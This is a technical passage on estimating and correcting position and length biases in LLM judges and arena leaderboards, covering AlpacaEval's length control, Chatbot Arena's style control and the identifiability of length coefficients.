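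The fits exclude ties, which made up 7 to 11 percent of verdicts. Counting a tie as half a win for each side led to the same qualitative conclusions. But neither method would show whether a judge declares ties more often in one order than in the other.

### Size and direction in real judges

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) found that most of the judges it tested favored the first answer. Later results are more mixed. Cai and colleagues estimated position effects for 21 judges and found that they varied considerably in size and direction. The effects tended to be larger for judges that changed more verdicts when the order of the answers changed.

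Most other studies report win rates. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, presented MT-Bench answers in both orders to another set of 21 judges and measured how far the first answer's share of wins was from one half. The distance ranged from 0.2 percentage points for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to 19.2 for Alibaba's Qwen 3 8B, with a median of 4.5. Gemini 2.5 Flash was at 12.5 points, so models from one developer can differ greatly. OpenAI's more recent GPT-5.4 was at 8.3, although Norman and colleagues had switched off its reasoning. Repeating the same question does not expose a position preference. Qwen 3 8B's verdicts were almost perfectly consistent from one run to the next (reliability 0.992), because its preference for one position was as stable as the rest of its behavior.

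Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) report in *OSCAR* that a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model chose the first answer in over 99 percent of its verdicts on swapped pairs. Across four data sets, including a position effect for each judge reduced the error in predicting new verdicts (measured by log loss) by 14 to 23 percent, more than accounting for either length or family preference did.

Judges can also favor the response shown second. *BayesJudge* (Zhang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) estimated position effects for three judges of news summaries, and all three favored the second summary. The effects are −0.22, −1.14 and −4.70 on the log-odds scale used here, so the first of two equally good summaries would win about 45, 24 and 1 percent of the verdicts that are not ties, respectively.

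Reward models have no position preference because they score each answer separately. *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (2026) found that answer order did not reduce the accuracy of reward models, but reduced accuracy by 8 to 24 percentage points in general-purpose judges from outside developers and by 10 to 45 points in judges trained specifically for the task.

### Whether one constant per judge is enough

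Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Judging the Judges*, found that position bias depends strongly on the quality gap between the answers and only weakly on length. The dependence on quality is consistent with a constant position effect on the log-odds scale, because such an effect changes more verdicts when the answers are close in quality. For example, if a judge has a constant effect of 0.8, the first answer wins 69 percent of the time when the two are equally good. When their quality differs by 3 units on the log-odds scale and the judge sees both orders equally often, the first wins only 54 percent of the time, because quality determines most of the verdicts. If the judge's two verdicts on a pair are independent, they contradict each other 57 percent of the time in the first case and 12 percent in the second.

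Contradiction rates are therefore weak evidence of whether the effect itself varies. Norman and colleagues found that the median rate rose from 9 percent on MT-Bench to 17 percent on JudgeBench, a harder benchmark with objectively correct answers. For Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, the rate rose from 8 to 25 percent, while agreement with the benchmark's labels fell from 84 to 66 percent. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 contradicted itself less on JudgeBench than on MT-Bench, and its agreement with the labels rose from 85 to 96 percent. Both changes would be expected if Llama's position effect stayed the same but it could not easily distinguish the harder answers, while Claude could clearly identify the correct ones. The position effect may also have changed.

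A better check counts the two kinds of contradiction separately. Under the model, a judge chooses the first answer in both orders *e*²ᵇ times as often as it chooses the second in both, and this ratio is the same for every pair because the quality gap cancels. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of judges, they chose the first answer in both orders 15.0 percent of the time and the second in both 4.2 percent. If all the judges had the same position effect, it would be half the logarithm of 15.0/4.2, or 0.64. An evaluator can compute the ratio separately for each task, or for pairs that someone else has rated as close or lopsided. If the ratio varies by more than chance would explain, a single constant cannot describe the position effect. *PRIMEAPE* reports a stronger lean when judges assess relevance (a position score of 0.20) than when they assess naturalness (0.06), but those scores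 may again reflect how close the answers were.

A change in how close the answers are in quality cannot turn a preference for the first answer into a preference for the second, so a reversal is harder to explain away. GPT-4o-mini was one of the three judges that favored the second summary in the study by Zhang and colleagues, but in *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), it chose the first answer in most of its verdicts on 21 of 29 questions. That is a small sample, and the two studies used different prompts and tasks, but the reversal suggests that an evaluator should estimate a judge's position effect for each task and prompt instead of relying on a published figure.

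Human judges give another reason to doubt that the position effect is the same for every pair. *False Discovery Rate Control and Statistical Quality Assessment of Annotators* (Xu, Xiong and colleagues, 2016) fits one position constant to each paid annotator. A constant works well for one annotator who, when comparing people's ages, clicked the left side 63 times and the right side never. But the paper also describes annotators who judge clear cases normally and click the same side only when a pair confuses them. A language model that behaved like this would have a large position effect on close pairs and almost none on the others.

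How much harm this does depends on the design. Cai and colleagues repeated their simulation with position effects that varied from pair to pair. When the standard deviation of this variation reached 1, the typical error in a judge's average effect was 0.114, up from 0.039 but still far below the 0.68 from ignoring position. However, the variation was random and unrelated to how close the items were. Suppose instead that in the triangle the effect is 0.6 for the two close pairs and 0.2 for A against C. The log-odds become 1.1, 1.1 and 1.2, and the triangle rule returns an effect of 1.0, larger than any of the real ones. The estimated quality gaps shrink to a fifth of their true size. The evaluator could not detect the error from these data, because the model has three free parameters and fits the three log-odds exactly. If the judge saw each pair in both orders, half the difference between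 the two log-odds would give the correct effect for that pair.

Swapped pairs also help when the Bradley–Terry model fails. If a judge's real preferences are partly cyclic, for example preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A, applying the triangle rule wrongly attributes the inconsistency to position. Zhang and colleagues avoid this error by giving every pair its own quality difference instead of deriving it from two scores. Cycles through other items then provide no information, and only a pair shown in both orders can separate the judge's preference for an answer from its preference for a position.

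The position effect is also harder to estimate when the items are whole models, as in DIAL. Two models may be equally good overall while their answers to particular questions differ widely in quality. If the gap is always 3 units, in either direction, a judge with a position effect of 0.8 picks the first answer only 54 percent of the time, as in the earlier example. A fit with one score per model would then give an estimate of 0.16. This correction is right for predicting the judge's average verdict on the two models, but it greatly understates how much position affects the verdict on a close pair of answers. The ratio of the two kinds of contradiction avoids this problem because it compares verdicts on the same two answers.

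Many evaluators already collect the data needed to estimate the position effect. Shibata and Miyamura (2025), in *LCES*, for example, ask a judge about each pair of essays in both orders and count contradictory verdicts as ties. This treats both essays alike but discards the direction of the contradictions, which reveals the position effect. Evaluators who keep the original verdicts can fit richer models. One swapped pair per task is enough to identify a separate effect for each task, provided the items keep the same scores across tasks. *Paired comparison models with strength-dependent ties and order effects* (2025) also lets the order effect depend on the strength of the items.

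## Length preference in AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena

The length of answers is harder to vary than the order in which they are shown, so most corrections for length preference use the answers as they are and estimate the preference by regression. This approach became common through AlpacaEval, an automatic benchmark for chatbots. Each model answers the same 805 instructions, and a GPT-4 Turbo judge compares each answer with one from a fixed baseline model, also GPT-4 Turbo. The judge gives a probability that the model's answer is better, and the model's win rate is the average of these probabilities over all instructions. The items being compared here are whole models, represented by their answers.

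AlpacaEval's developers randomized the display order but did not at first correct for length, because human readers in their data had a similar preference for longer answers. Once the benchmark had a public leaderboard, model developers could raise their win rates by making their models more verbose. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) therefore estimates what a model's win rate would be if its answers were as long as the baseline's.

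### The regression

For model *m*, the baseline 0 and instruction *x*, the log-odds that the judge prefers the model's answer are

(*s*ₘ − *s*₀) + φₘ*d* + (ψₘ − ψ₀)γₓ

The first term is the difference in quality between the two models. In the second, *d* measures how much longer the model's answer is than the baseline's, and φ is the length coefficient. To get *d*, we divide the difference in length by its standard deviation and take the hyperbolic tangent, which keeps the result between −1 and 1. An answer longer by one standard deviation has a *d* of 0.76, and one longer by two has 0.96, so further length adds little. In the third term, γ is how hard the instruction is for the baseline, and ψ is how strongly a model's results depend on that difficulty. For example, if the baseline is unusually good at coding, other models will beat it less often on coding instructions.

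The fitting has two steps. The first is a joint regression over all the models on the leaderboard, which estimates a difficulty for each instruction with the multiplier ψₘ − ψ₀ fixed at 1. The second holds those difficulties fixed and runs a separate regression for each model to estimate its quality difference, length coefficient and multiplier, so adding a new model doesn't change the existing scores.

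To correct a win rate, we set *d* to zero, compute the predicted probability for each instruction and average the results. The baseline still scores 50 percent against itself, and the win rates of two models against each other still add up to 100 percent.

### Tests of the correction

Dubois and colleagues asked models to be as concise as possible or as detailed as possible, and compared the results with those from the standard prompt. A good correction should reduce the effect of these instructions on win rates. The table gives the raw and then the corrected win rates, in percent.

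| Model | Concise prompt | Standard prompt | Verbose prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo (the baseline) | 22.9 → 41.9 | 50.0 → 50.0 | 64.3 → 51.6 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 9.4 → 21.6 | 15.8 → 30.2 | 23.2 → 33.8 |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2 → 18.2 | 15.7 → 25.3 | 24.4 → 30.3 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7 → 23.0 | 18.3 → 23.7 | 24.6 → 23.2 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 7.4 → 15.8 | 9.2 → 19.3 | 12.8 → 22.0 |

The baseline's range shrank from 41 percentage points to 10, and Mixtral's almost disappeared. GPT-3.5 Turbo's range shrank from 0.61 to 0.41 in log-odds but grew slightly in percentage points, from 5.4 to 6.2. This happened because the correction also moved all three of its win rates closer to 50 percent, where the same change in log-odds corresponds to more percentage points. Some of the remaining differences may be real differences in quality, since a concise answer can leave out something useful.

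The correction also changed the leaderboard. The June 2023 version of GPT-4, whose answers were just over half as long as the baseline's, rose 20 places. An open model based on Mistral, whose answers were about a quarter longer than the baseline's, fell eight places.

Dubois and colleagues then compared the rankings with Chatbot Arena, a website where the public votes on pairs of anonymous answers. Across 38 models, the correction raised the rank correlation from 0.94 to 0.98, though the evidence for an improvement is suggestive but not strong (*p* = 0.07). The voters may also prefer longer answers, so a closer match with their votes does not show that the correction removed exactly the right amount of length bias.

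### What identifies the length coefficient

The length coefficient is identifiable because the difference in length between a model's answer and the baseline's varies across instructions. If the difference were always the same, *d* would be constant, and we could not use the verdicts to separate its effect from the model's quality, just as we cannot for single answers of fixed length.

Suppose that, on equally difficult instructions, a model wins 30 percent of the comparisons in which *d* is −0.6 and 40 percent of those in which *d* is −0.2. The log-odds are −0.85 and −0.41, so they rise by 0.44 when *d* rises by 0.4, and the length coefficient is 1.1. Extending the line to *d* = 0 gives log-odds of −0.18, which is a corrected win rate of 45 percent. If all the model's answers are shorter than the baseline's, this figure is an extrapolation, because none of the comparisons has *d* = 0.

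The calculation attributes the whole rise to the judge's preference for length. This is correct only if length is uncorrelated with quality within a model's answers, once the instruction term has allowed for difficulty. If quality instead rises by λ for each unit of *d*, the log-odds rise by φ + λ per unit, and the verdicts determine only this sum.

If λ is positive, the correction treats real quality as bias. λ can also be negative, for instance if a model rambles when it doesn't know the answer, and then the correction is too small.

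The instruction term makes the assumption more plausible, because the instructions on which the baseline is weak may also need long answers. But the term gives each instruction a single difficulty for all models, so it cannot represent a model that writes long, excellent code and short, poor poems unless other models have the same pattern.

Fitting a separate length coefficient for each model is another weakness. The same judge gives all the verdicts, so its preference for length should be much the same whichever model wrote the answer. Differences between the coefficients may partly reflect how length correlates with quality in each model's answers.

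### The truncation attack

A developer can exploit this weakness by deliberately making length correlate with quality. Dubois and colleagues took a set of GPT-4's answers, kept those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long, and cut the rest to a few characters. Most of the answers were then useless, so the raw win rate was only 3.7 percent. But the regression attributed the shortened answers' losses to length and used the few intact answers to predict how the model would do at equal length. The corrected win rate was 25.9 percent.

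The length coefficient is identifiable in these data, because the answers vary greatly in length. The assumption that λ is zero is what fails.

As a safeguard, Dubois and colleagues added a weak penalty that pulls φ towards zero, so the fit attributes poor results to length only where the model term cannot explain them. The penalty lowered the manipulated win rate to 12.2 percent and had almost no effect on ordinary models. The manipulated rate was still more than three times the raw figure.

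Two simpler corrections differed in how easily they could be manipulated. One averages a model's win rate on answers longer than the baseline's with its win rate on shorter ones. Truncating answers raised this score by 40.8 points, because a few longer answers can determine half of it. The other divides the win rate by a function of the average length difference. It was harder to manipulate than the regression, with a gain of 3.6 points compared with 8.5, but its correlation with Chatbot Arena was slightly lower, at 0.96.

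### Style control in Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena applied the same idea to human votes in August 2024. Visitors to the site enter a prompt, read answers from two anonymous models and choose the better one, and a Bradley–Terry model turns the votes into a ranking. *Does style matter?*, by LMSYS, the research group that ran the site, describes adding four style features to the Bradley–Terry model: length, and the numbers of headers, lists and bold passages. Each feature is the difference between the two answers' values divided by their sum, then standardized. Before standardization, a gap of 20 tokens (the word fragments that models process) gives a length feature of 0.02 for answers of 520 and 500 tokens, but 0.33 for answers of 40 and 20 tokens.

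Chatbot Arena fits one coefficient per feature for all models, so a single developer who truncated answers would have much less influence on it than in AlpacaEval. Most of the information about the coefficients comes from variation around each model's usual style, because the model's own score can account for the effect of that usual style. As in AlpacaEval, the method assumes that a model's longer answers are not also its better ones.

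The length coefficient was 0.249, so an answer one standard deviation longer than its opponent would win about 56 percent of otherwise even votes. The coefficients for lists, headers and bold text were only 0.031, 0.024 and 0.019. When LMSYS left length out of the regression, they rose to 0.111, 0.044 and 0.056, because longer answers tend to have more formatting.

These effects are large enough to change a ranking. On the Arena scale, 400 points correspond to odds of 10 to 1, so a model whose answers were always one standard deviation longer than its opponents' would lose 43 points of its lead. After the correction, Grok-2 mini fell from joint sixth to 18th and GPT-4o mini from joint sixth to 11th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to tenth overall and from 14th to seventh on a subset of hard prompts.

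Chatbot Arena later became LMArena and is now called Arena. In April 2025, LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* added controls for the number of emoji and the answer's tone, which a language model classified on a five-step scale from very negative to very positive. Length still had the largest coefficient, at 0.238, compared with 0.029 for a very positive tone, −0.026 for a neutral tone and close to zero for emoji. With these controls, Grok 3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell in the ranking, while Claude 3.7 rose.

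Some of the tone results are hard to call bias. Very negative answers beat mildly negative ones in 65 percent of votes. Arena suggests that this reflects users who asked the chatbot to "roast" them, in which case the harsh answer did what the user wanted.

### Current use

LLM Reference's *Chatbot Arena*, a third-party tracker, lists style control as the default view of the main leaderboard's text ranking of 28 October 2026. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data*, which accompanied the release of 140,000 conversations in July 2025, reports that the style-control coefficients were fairly stable over time.

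The same correction does not suit every task. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) records that the search leaderboard returned to an ordinary Bradley–Terry ranking by default in August 2025, because style had different effects there. In May 2026, Arena added terms for two other biases it had found in votes from ordinary chats that the site turns into comparisons partway through. Voters favored the answer on the left, and models had an advantage if the earlier replies in the chat came from the same organization. Both conditions vary across a model's comparisons, so the fit can separate their effects from the model's quality.

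Other leaderboards have adopted the approach. Arena-Hard-v2, which uses a language model as judge, includes a length feature in its Bradley–Terry fit (*Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude*, 2026). Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a leaderboard based on human votes, where answers 2,000 tokens shorter than their opponents won 20 percent of the time and answers 2,000 tokens longer won 67 percent.

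Scale AI also corrects for loading time, because users preferred answers that took longer to appear, perhaps taking the wait as a sign of thoroughness. Correcting for loading time alone moved Claude Opus 4.1 with extended thinking from second place to seventh. But if a model thinks longest on the questions where thinking improves the answer most, this correction also removes some of the credit it earned for better answers.

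### When length is part of quality

The same objection applies to length. LMSYS acknowledges that an answer to a reasoning question may be both longer and better because it explains its steps. Many users may want that extra detail, and a ranking that removes the effect of length will predict their choices less well.

In *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, Hu, Song and colleagues (2024) argue that judges respond mainly to the amount of information in an answer, which usually grows with length. When they repeated GPT-4's answers three times, which adds length but no information, the repeated versions did worse than the originals. They also collected human verdicts on answers that GPT-4 wrote under three different prompts. The table shows the win rates against AlpacaEval's usual reference answers and, in the last column, against references of similar length.

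| Prompt | Human raters | Judge, raw | Judge, corrected | Human raters, similar lengths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 10.8 | 16.0 | 35.2 | 29.6 |
| Detailed | 61.6 | 65.8 | 54.1 | 56.0 |
| Detailed, relevant and logical | 66.7 | 70.2 | 49.4 | 58.9 |

The raw win rates were within about 5 points of the human ones, whereas the corrected rates were off by 24, 7 and 17 points. Hu and colleagues conclude that the correction is unreliable. However, the correction is meant to estimate the win rate at equal length, so the last column is a fairer standard than the first, where human raters compared answers of unequal length. Compared with the last column, the corrected rates are off by about 6, 2 and 10 points. This comparison is also imperfect, because GPT-4 wrote new reference answers to fit each range of lengths, and they may have differed in quality from the usual ones.

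The length people prefer also depends on the question. In *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025) contrast open-ended requests for an explanation, where people tend to prefer detail, with specific factual questions, where they prefer a direct answer. In their experiments, an ordinary reward model agreed with people's choices 62.2 percent of the time. Two methods that suppress the effect of length on every question lowered agreement to 59.1 and 57.9 percent, while a method that learns how much length should count for each question reached 63.2 percent.

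These results support a correction that varies with the question, but the advantage over no correction is only one percentage point. Agreement with people is also an ambiguous measure, because if people have a length bias of their own, a method that removes length bias will agree with them less often.

Independent tests of ability might settle whether rankings are better with or without style control, but so far they have not. *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) studied 137,293 votes from Compar:IA, a chatbot arena run by the French government that also uses style control by default. On Compar:IA's live leaderboard in July 2026, style control moved GPT-5.3 from 47th place to first and Mistral Medium from second to 28th.

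Using the research data, Zilinskas and colleagues compared three rankings with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. For the 38 models in both sources, the rank correlation was 0.72 without any correction, 0.70 after correcting for formatting, and 0.64 after correcting for formatting, length and language together. Chance could easily explain the difference between the first two. Correcting for formatting also slightly lowered the correlation with the other six benchmarks they checked, but chance could also explain each of those differences. GPT-5.3 and Mistral Medium were not among the 38 models, so the index cannot be used to check whether the two largest changes were improvements.

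Their analysis also shows how much of the link between style and winning comes from differences between models. An extra standard deviation of bold text was associated with 29 percent higher odds of winning when the regression ignored which model wrote each answer, and 11 percent when it gave each model its own score. The estimate fell because models that use more bold text also win more often for other reasons. The remaining 11 percent could arise because voters like bold text or because answers with more of it are better organized. Zilinskas and colleagues conclude that the votes are not enough to distinguish these explanations, and they recommend publishing the raw and corrected rankings side by side.

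An experiment that changes the length of answers gives stronger evidence of length's effect than a regression on their existing lengths. For *JudgmentBench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 wrote answers to 30 legal tasks at three levels of quality, and 51 lawyers compared them. The better answers were usually longer. The researchers then had the weaker answers rewritten to be longer than the better ones, and lawyers from the first round judged 300 of the new pairs. Length accounted for about 66 percent of the lawyers' original above-chance preference for the better answers. This estimate assumes that being longer helps the better answer as much as being shorter hurts it, and that the rewriting changed nothing else that mattered to the lawyers. *JudgmentBench* does not treat the whole effect as bias, because good legal work often needs extra space to cover exceptions and competing interpretations.

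## When length bias and quality cannot be separated

AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena rank whole models, whose answers vary in length from prompt to prompt. Many evaluations instead compare single answers, each of which has only one length. For example, a developer may want a judge to find the best five of 30 answers to the same question. A regression on these comparisons still returns a length coefficient and a corrected ranking, but the judge's verdicts do not determine that coefficient.

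*Ask the Right Comparison* (Xu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) proposed a regression of this kind for picking the best few answers, and argued that its length coefficient can be identified from the verdicts. A later version of the paper, retitled *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, keeps the regression but proves that the coefficient cannot be identified from them.

The experiments use answers of known quality. Each answer is an overview of the Moon made of six statements from a bank of 12 true and 12 false ones, and its quality is the number of true statements minus the number of false ones. Each pool has 30 answers. Half contain only the statements, and the other half follow each statement with a clause that sounds authoritative but adds no information. Xu and colleagues assigned these clauses at random and rejected any draw in which elaboration and quality had a correlation of 0.12 or more.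 The judge compares every pair in both orders, for a total of 870 comparisons per pool. The fifteen judges in the later version range from small open models, such as Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8.

### Why more comparisons do not help

Let *s* be an answer's quality, *x* its length (here 1 if it is elaborated and 0 if it is bare) and φ the judge's length coefficient. Leaving out the position effect, the log-odds that answer *i* beats answer *j* are

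*s*ᵢ − *s*ⱼ + φ(*x*ᵢ − *x*ⱼ)

Suppose we add δ*x* to the quality of every answer and reduce φ by δ. The difference in quality goes up by δ(*x*ᵢ − *x*ⱼ) and the length term goes down by the same amount. The log-odds stay the same for every pair, so the old and new values predict the same verdicts. Since δ can be any number, every value of φ fits equally well.

The proof holds whichever pairs the judge compares and however often, so choosing different pairs cannot separate length bias from quality. It assumes only that each answer has its own free quality parameter and one fixed length. It therefore also applies to formatting, tone and other fixed features of an answer, but not to display order, which varies between comparisons.

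Suppose answers A and B are long and answers C and D are short. The comparisons determine each answer's apparent quality, *s* + φ*x*, up to a shared additive constant.

| Answer | Length | Apparent quality | Quality if φ = 0 | Quality if φ = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | −0.2 |
| B | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | −1.0 |
| C | 0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| D | 0 | −1.2 | −1.2 | −1.2 |

The last two columns give the same odds for every pair, including a 73 percent chance that A beats C. But A is the best answer if the judge is indifferent to length, and C is the best if the length coefficient is 1.2.

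Length bias and quality can be inseparable even when the comparisons include some between answers of equal length, at least one between answers of different lengths, and some pair in both orders. The first version of the paper argued that these three kinds of comparison would be enough. For the four answers above, comparing A with B gives their gap in quality, 0.8, and comparing C with D gives theirs, 1.2. Comparing A with C gives 1.0, but this is the sum of their gap in quality and the length coefficient φ. Every other comparison between a long answer and a short one contains the same unknown φ, so we cannot work out from the judge's verdicts how good the long answers are relative to the short ones.

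Statisticians already knew the general result, and Xu and colleagues acknowledge that it would not surprise a psychometrician. *Inference in a generalized Bradley-Terry model for paired comparisons with covariates* (2025) gives the general form of the design-matrix test, for any number of features. Dong, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Statistical ranking with dynamic covariates*, apply their model to tennis. The model can separate the effect of a player's age from the player's ability because age changes from match to match, but it cannot do this for height, which stays the same throughout a career. For fixed features like height, they prove that the best fit is an ordinary ranking whose scores the analyst then divides between ability and features.

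Xu and colleagues also checked the result on real verdicts from four open-weight judges, using pools of 16 to 80 answers. In each pool they fixed the length coefficient at nine values, from one unit below its estimate to one unit above, and refitted everything else. They compared the nine fits by the natural logarithm of the probability each gave to the observed verdicts, measured in *nats*. An improvement of one nat makes the observed verdicts about 2.7 times as probable, and an improvement of 10 nats makes them about 22,000 times as probable.

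The nine fits differed by 0.0000 nats in all 48 pools. Even the largest pools, which had 6,320 comparisons each, 26 times as many as the smallest, provided no basis for choosing one length coefficient over another.

### What the prior decides

The software still reports a single length coefficient because the method's prior penalizes large qualities and large bias coefficients. We can work out the value that results from these penalties.

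Write *q* for apparent quality. The fit to the verdicts depends only on *q*, so once *q* is settled, the penalties alone determine how to divide it. For a given length coefficient φ, the qualities are *q* − φ*x*, and the total penalty is proportional to

Σ(*q*ᵢ − φ*x*ᵢ)² + *r*φ²

where *r* is the strength of the penalty on φ relative to the penalty on the qualities, and both *q* and *x* are measured from their averages. Setting the derivative to zero gives the value that the software reports:

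φ = Σ*x*ᵢ*q*ᵢ / (Σ*x*ᵢ² + *r*)

Without *r*, this is the slope of an ordinary regression of apparent quality on length. The prior therefore treats as bias any part of apparent quality that varies linearly with length. In the example, apparent quality averages 0.6 for the long answers and −0.6 for the short ones, so the slope is 1.2 and the fit favors C as the best answer.

The penalty on φ is meant to protect judges that have no length bias, but it has little effect here. Xu and colleagues set *r* to 0.1. In a pool with 15 elaborated and 15 bare answers, the sum of the *x*² is 7.5, so the penalty lowers the coefficient by only about 1 percent. The penalty on the qualities has a much larger effect, because one large coefficient incurs a smaller penalty than high and low qualities spread across 30 answers.

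In the formula, the verdicts determine how apparent quality varies with length, but the prior attributes that variation to bias. Even a perfectly fair judge would get a positive length coefficient if it compared answers whose quality increased with length. This contradicts the abstract of the first version, which said that the prior lets "the data decide which biases a given judge actually exhibits." The later version describes the coefficients as products of the prior and warns against reading them as absolute measurements of bias.

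The formula also explains why a much simpler correction found the best answers as often as the full method. The simpler correction fits an ordinary Bradley–Terry model, regresses the scores on length and ranks the answers by their residuals. Across five biased judges, both methods had an average recall of 0.85. When the judge has compared every pair, the two methods are nearly the same calculation. Both produce corrected scores that barely correlate with length, whether or not the longer answers were better, so those scores can't be used to find out if they were.

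Fan, Hou and Yu (2022), in *Uncertainty Quantification of MLE for Entity Ranking with Covariates*, state the same assumption explicitly. Their model gives each item a score for its features plus an intrinsic score, and requires the intrinsic scores to be uncorrelated with the features. This is the same split as above with *r* set to zero. The choice of split doesn't affect the rankings in their applications, because they rank items by the total. For example, a basketball team that is good at three-point shots deserves credit for them, so both parts should count towards its rank. A correction for length bias removes the feature score, so an incorrect split can change the ranking.

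### When the assumption pays

The assumption holds for the Moon answers because the researchers made elaboration almost uncorrelated with quality. The table shows the judges for which the correction helped most. *Recall* is the share of the true top five that appears in the estimated top five.

| Judge | Pools | Uncorrected recall | Corrected recall | 95% interval for the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
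| Llama 3.1 8B | 10 | 0.50 | 0.82 | 0.24 to 0.40 |
| Qwen 2.5 Coder 7B | 10 | 0.64 | 0.86 | 0.16 to 0.28 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 3 | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.20 to 0.40 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 5 | 0.56 | 0.76 | 0.08 to 0.32 |
| DeepSeek-chat | 5 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.04 to 0.40 |

Recall rose by 0.20 to 0.32, which means finding between one and two more of the five best answers. Only the results for Llama and Qwen are statistically significant on their own. With five pools or fewer, the exact test that Xu and colleagues used cannot return a *p*-value below 0.05, however large the gain. Recall also improved on a different subject, rising from 0.46 to 0.72 for Llama on answers about Python and basic algorithms. The usual remedy for position bias, showing each pair in both orders and taking a majority vote, left average recall on the Moon answers at 0.61 because it does not correct for length.

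Most of the stronger judges found all five of the best answers without the correction, so it could not improve their recall. The evidence for some of them is thin, since Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each have only one pool. Correction lowered Claude Haiku 4.5's recall by 0.07, or one of the 15 answers it had to find across three pools. In simulations with an unbiased judge, correction lowered recall from 0.86 to 0.79. Estimating an unnecessary coefficient adds error even when length and quality are unrelated.

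When length and quality are related, correcting for length can reduce recall. In SummEval, a collection of machine-written news summaries with human quality scores, longer summaries tend to score higher, and the correction reduced recall from 0.52 to 0.43. On Nectar, which has seven answers to each prompt and rankings by GPT-4, recall of the best two answers fell from 0.58 to 0.52. The Nectar result is harder to interpret because GPT-4's rankings favor more detailed answers and may share the judge's length bias.

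Suppose true quality rises by λ for each unit of length. Ignoring the small effect of *r*, the prior's coefficient is then φ + λ, the same sum that an AlpacaEval regression measures when a model's longer answers are also its better ones. Each answer gets φ too much credit per unit of length before the correction and λ too little afterwards, so the correction should reduce the errors only if λ is smaller than φ in absolute value. The stronger the length bias, the stronger the real link between length and quality can be before correction stops helping.

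In simulations by Xu and colleagues, the benefit of correction shrank and then turned into a loss as the correlation between quality and length rose. The loss began at a correlation of 0.50 in their standard setup, at 0.22 when the judge's bias was half as strong, and at 0.60 when it was three times as strong. The crossing point also depended on pool size, and was 0.22 in pools of 15 answers. Xu and colleagues warn against using any of these figures as a threshold for new tasks. Applying one would also require knowing the correlation between length and true quality, which is the information the evaluator lacks.

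Results on LLMBar, a benchmark for judges with human labels for the better answer in each pair, appear to strongly support correcting for length and formatting. Some parts of LLMBar are adversarial, meaning that the worse answer was chosen to look attractive. On one of these, Neighbor, GPT-4o-mini preferred the longer answer in 40 percent of pairs, although the longer answer was better in only 13 percent. The correction raised its agreement with the human labels from 58 to 86 percent. Agreement rose from 63 to 80 percent on another adversarial part and fell from 94 to 93 percent on a part with ordinary pairs.

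However, this correction relied on human labels rather than a prior. Xu and colleagues trained a regression on LLMBar's labels to predict the better answer from the judge's score and the differences in length and formatting, so the labels determined how much length counted. They then tested the regression on pairs it had not seen. On Neighbor, always picking the shorter answer, without using the judge at all, would be right about 87 percent of the time. The experiment shows that human labels can be used to correct a judge's length bias, but it gives no evidence that unlabeled verdicts can.

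### The same content at two lengths

A different set of answers can identify the length coefficient without labels. Suppose someone lengthens answer C to match the length of answer A without changing C's content. The judge, which has no position effect, prefers the long version to the short one 80 percent of the time, so the log-odds are about 1.4. Both versions have the same quality, so the length coefficient must be 1.4. A's apparent lead over C was 1.0, so C is the better answer by 0.4. If the judge had chosen each version half the time, the length coefficient would be 0 and A would be better by 1.0.

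This works because the two versions share one quality score. In the design matrix, the row that compares them has zeros in all the quality columns and a 1 in the length column, so no combination of the quality columns can equal the length column. The earlier proof also no longer applies. If we add δ*x* to every quality, the two versions of C need different increases, but they share one quality, so δ has to be zero. One pair is enough for the whole pool, provided the judge gives the same credit for length to every answer. If the judge has a position effect, we need to show it the pair in both orders.

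Xu and colleagues built pools in which each set of statements appeared once in bare form and once with elaboration. When they analyzed the verdicts with a separate quality for every answer, the fits at the nine length coefficients differed by 0.0000 nats. The fits differed by between 10.8 and 172.7 nats when both versions of the same statements shared a quality. Even a difference of 10.8 nats means that the observed verdicts are about 49,000 times as probable under the best of the nine values as under the worst.

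The verdicts were identical in both analyses, so all of this information came from knowing that the two versions were equally good. That knowledge was secure here because the elaborating clauses contained no facts. An evaluator who gave the same score to two versions of unequal quality would get an equally precise but wrong estimate.

If a judge always chooses the elaborated version of the same content, as GPT-4o-mini did, comparing only the two versions still gives no finite estimate of the length coefficient. The evaluator then also needs comparisons in which the longer answer is worse, such as the long version of a poor answer against the short version of a good one. If the long version starts to lose when the other answer has two more correct statements, the length coefficient is roughly equal to the effect of two correct statements.

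It is hard to change only the length of a real answer. A language model that rewrites an answer may also correct typos or change the tone, and the judge may respond to those changes. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) found such side effects when they had a model reverse the sentiment of answers and then reverse it again. A reward model should have scored the final texts about the same as the originals, but the distribution of scores shifted.

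One solution is to rewrite every answer twice and compare the two rewrites, leaving out the original. Suppose a short answer contains typos and scores 1.0. A longer rewrite scores 2.0, but 0.3 of the increase comes from correcting the typos, so comparing it with the original would overstate the effect of length as 1.0. Shortening the long version produces a second rewrite that also has no typos and scores 1.3. The difference between the two rewrites is 0.7, which is the effect of length alone.

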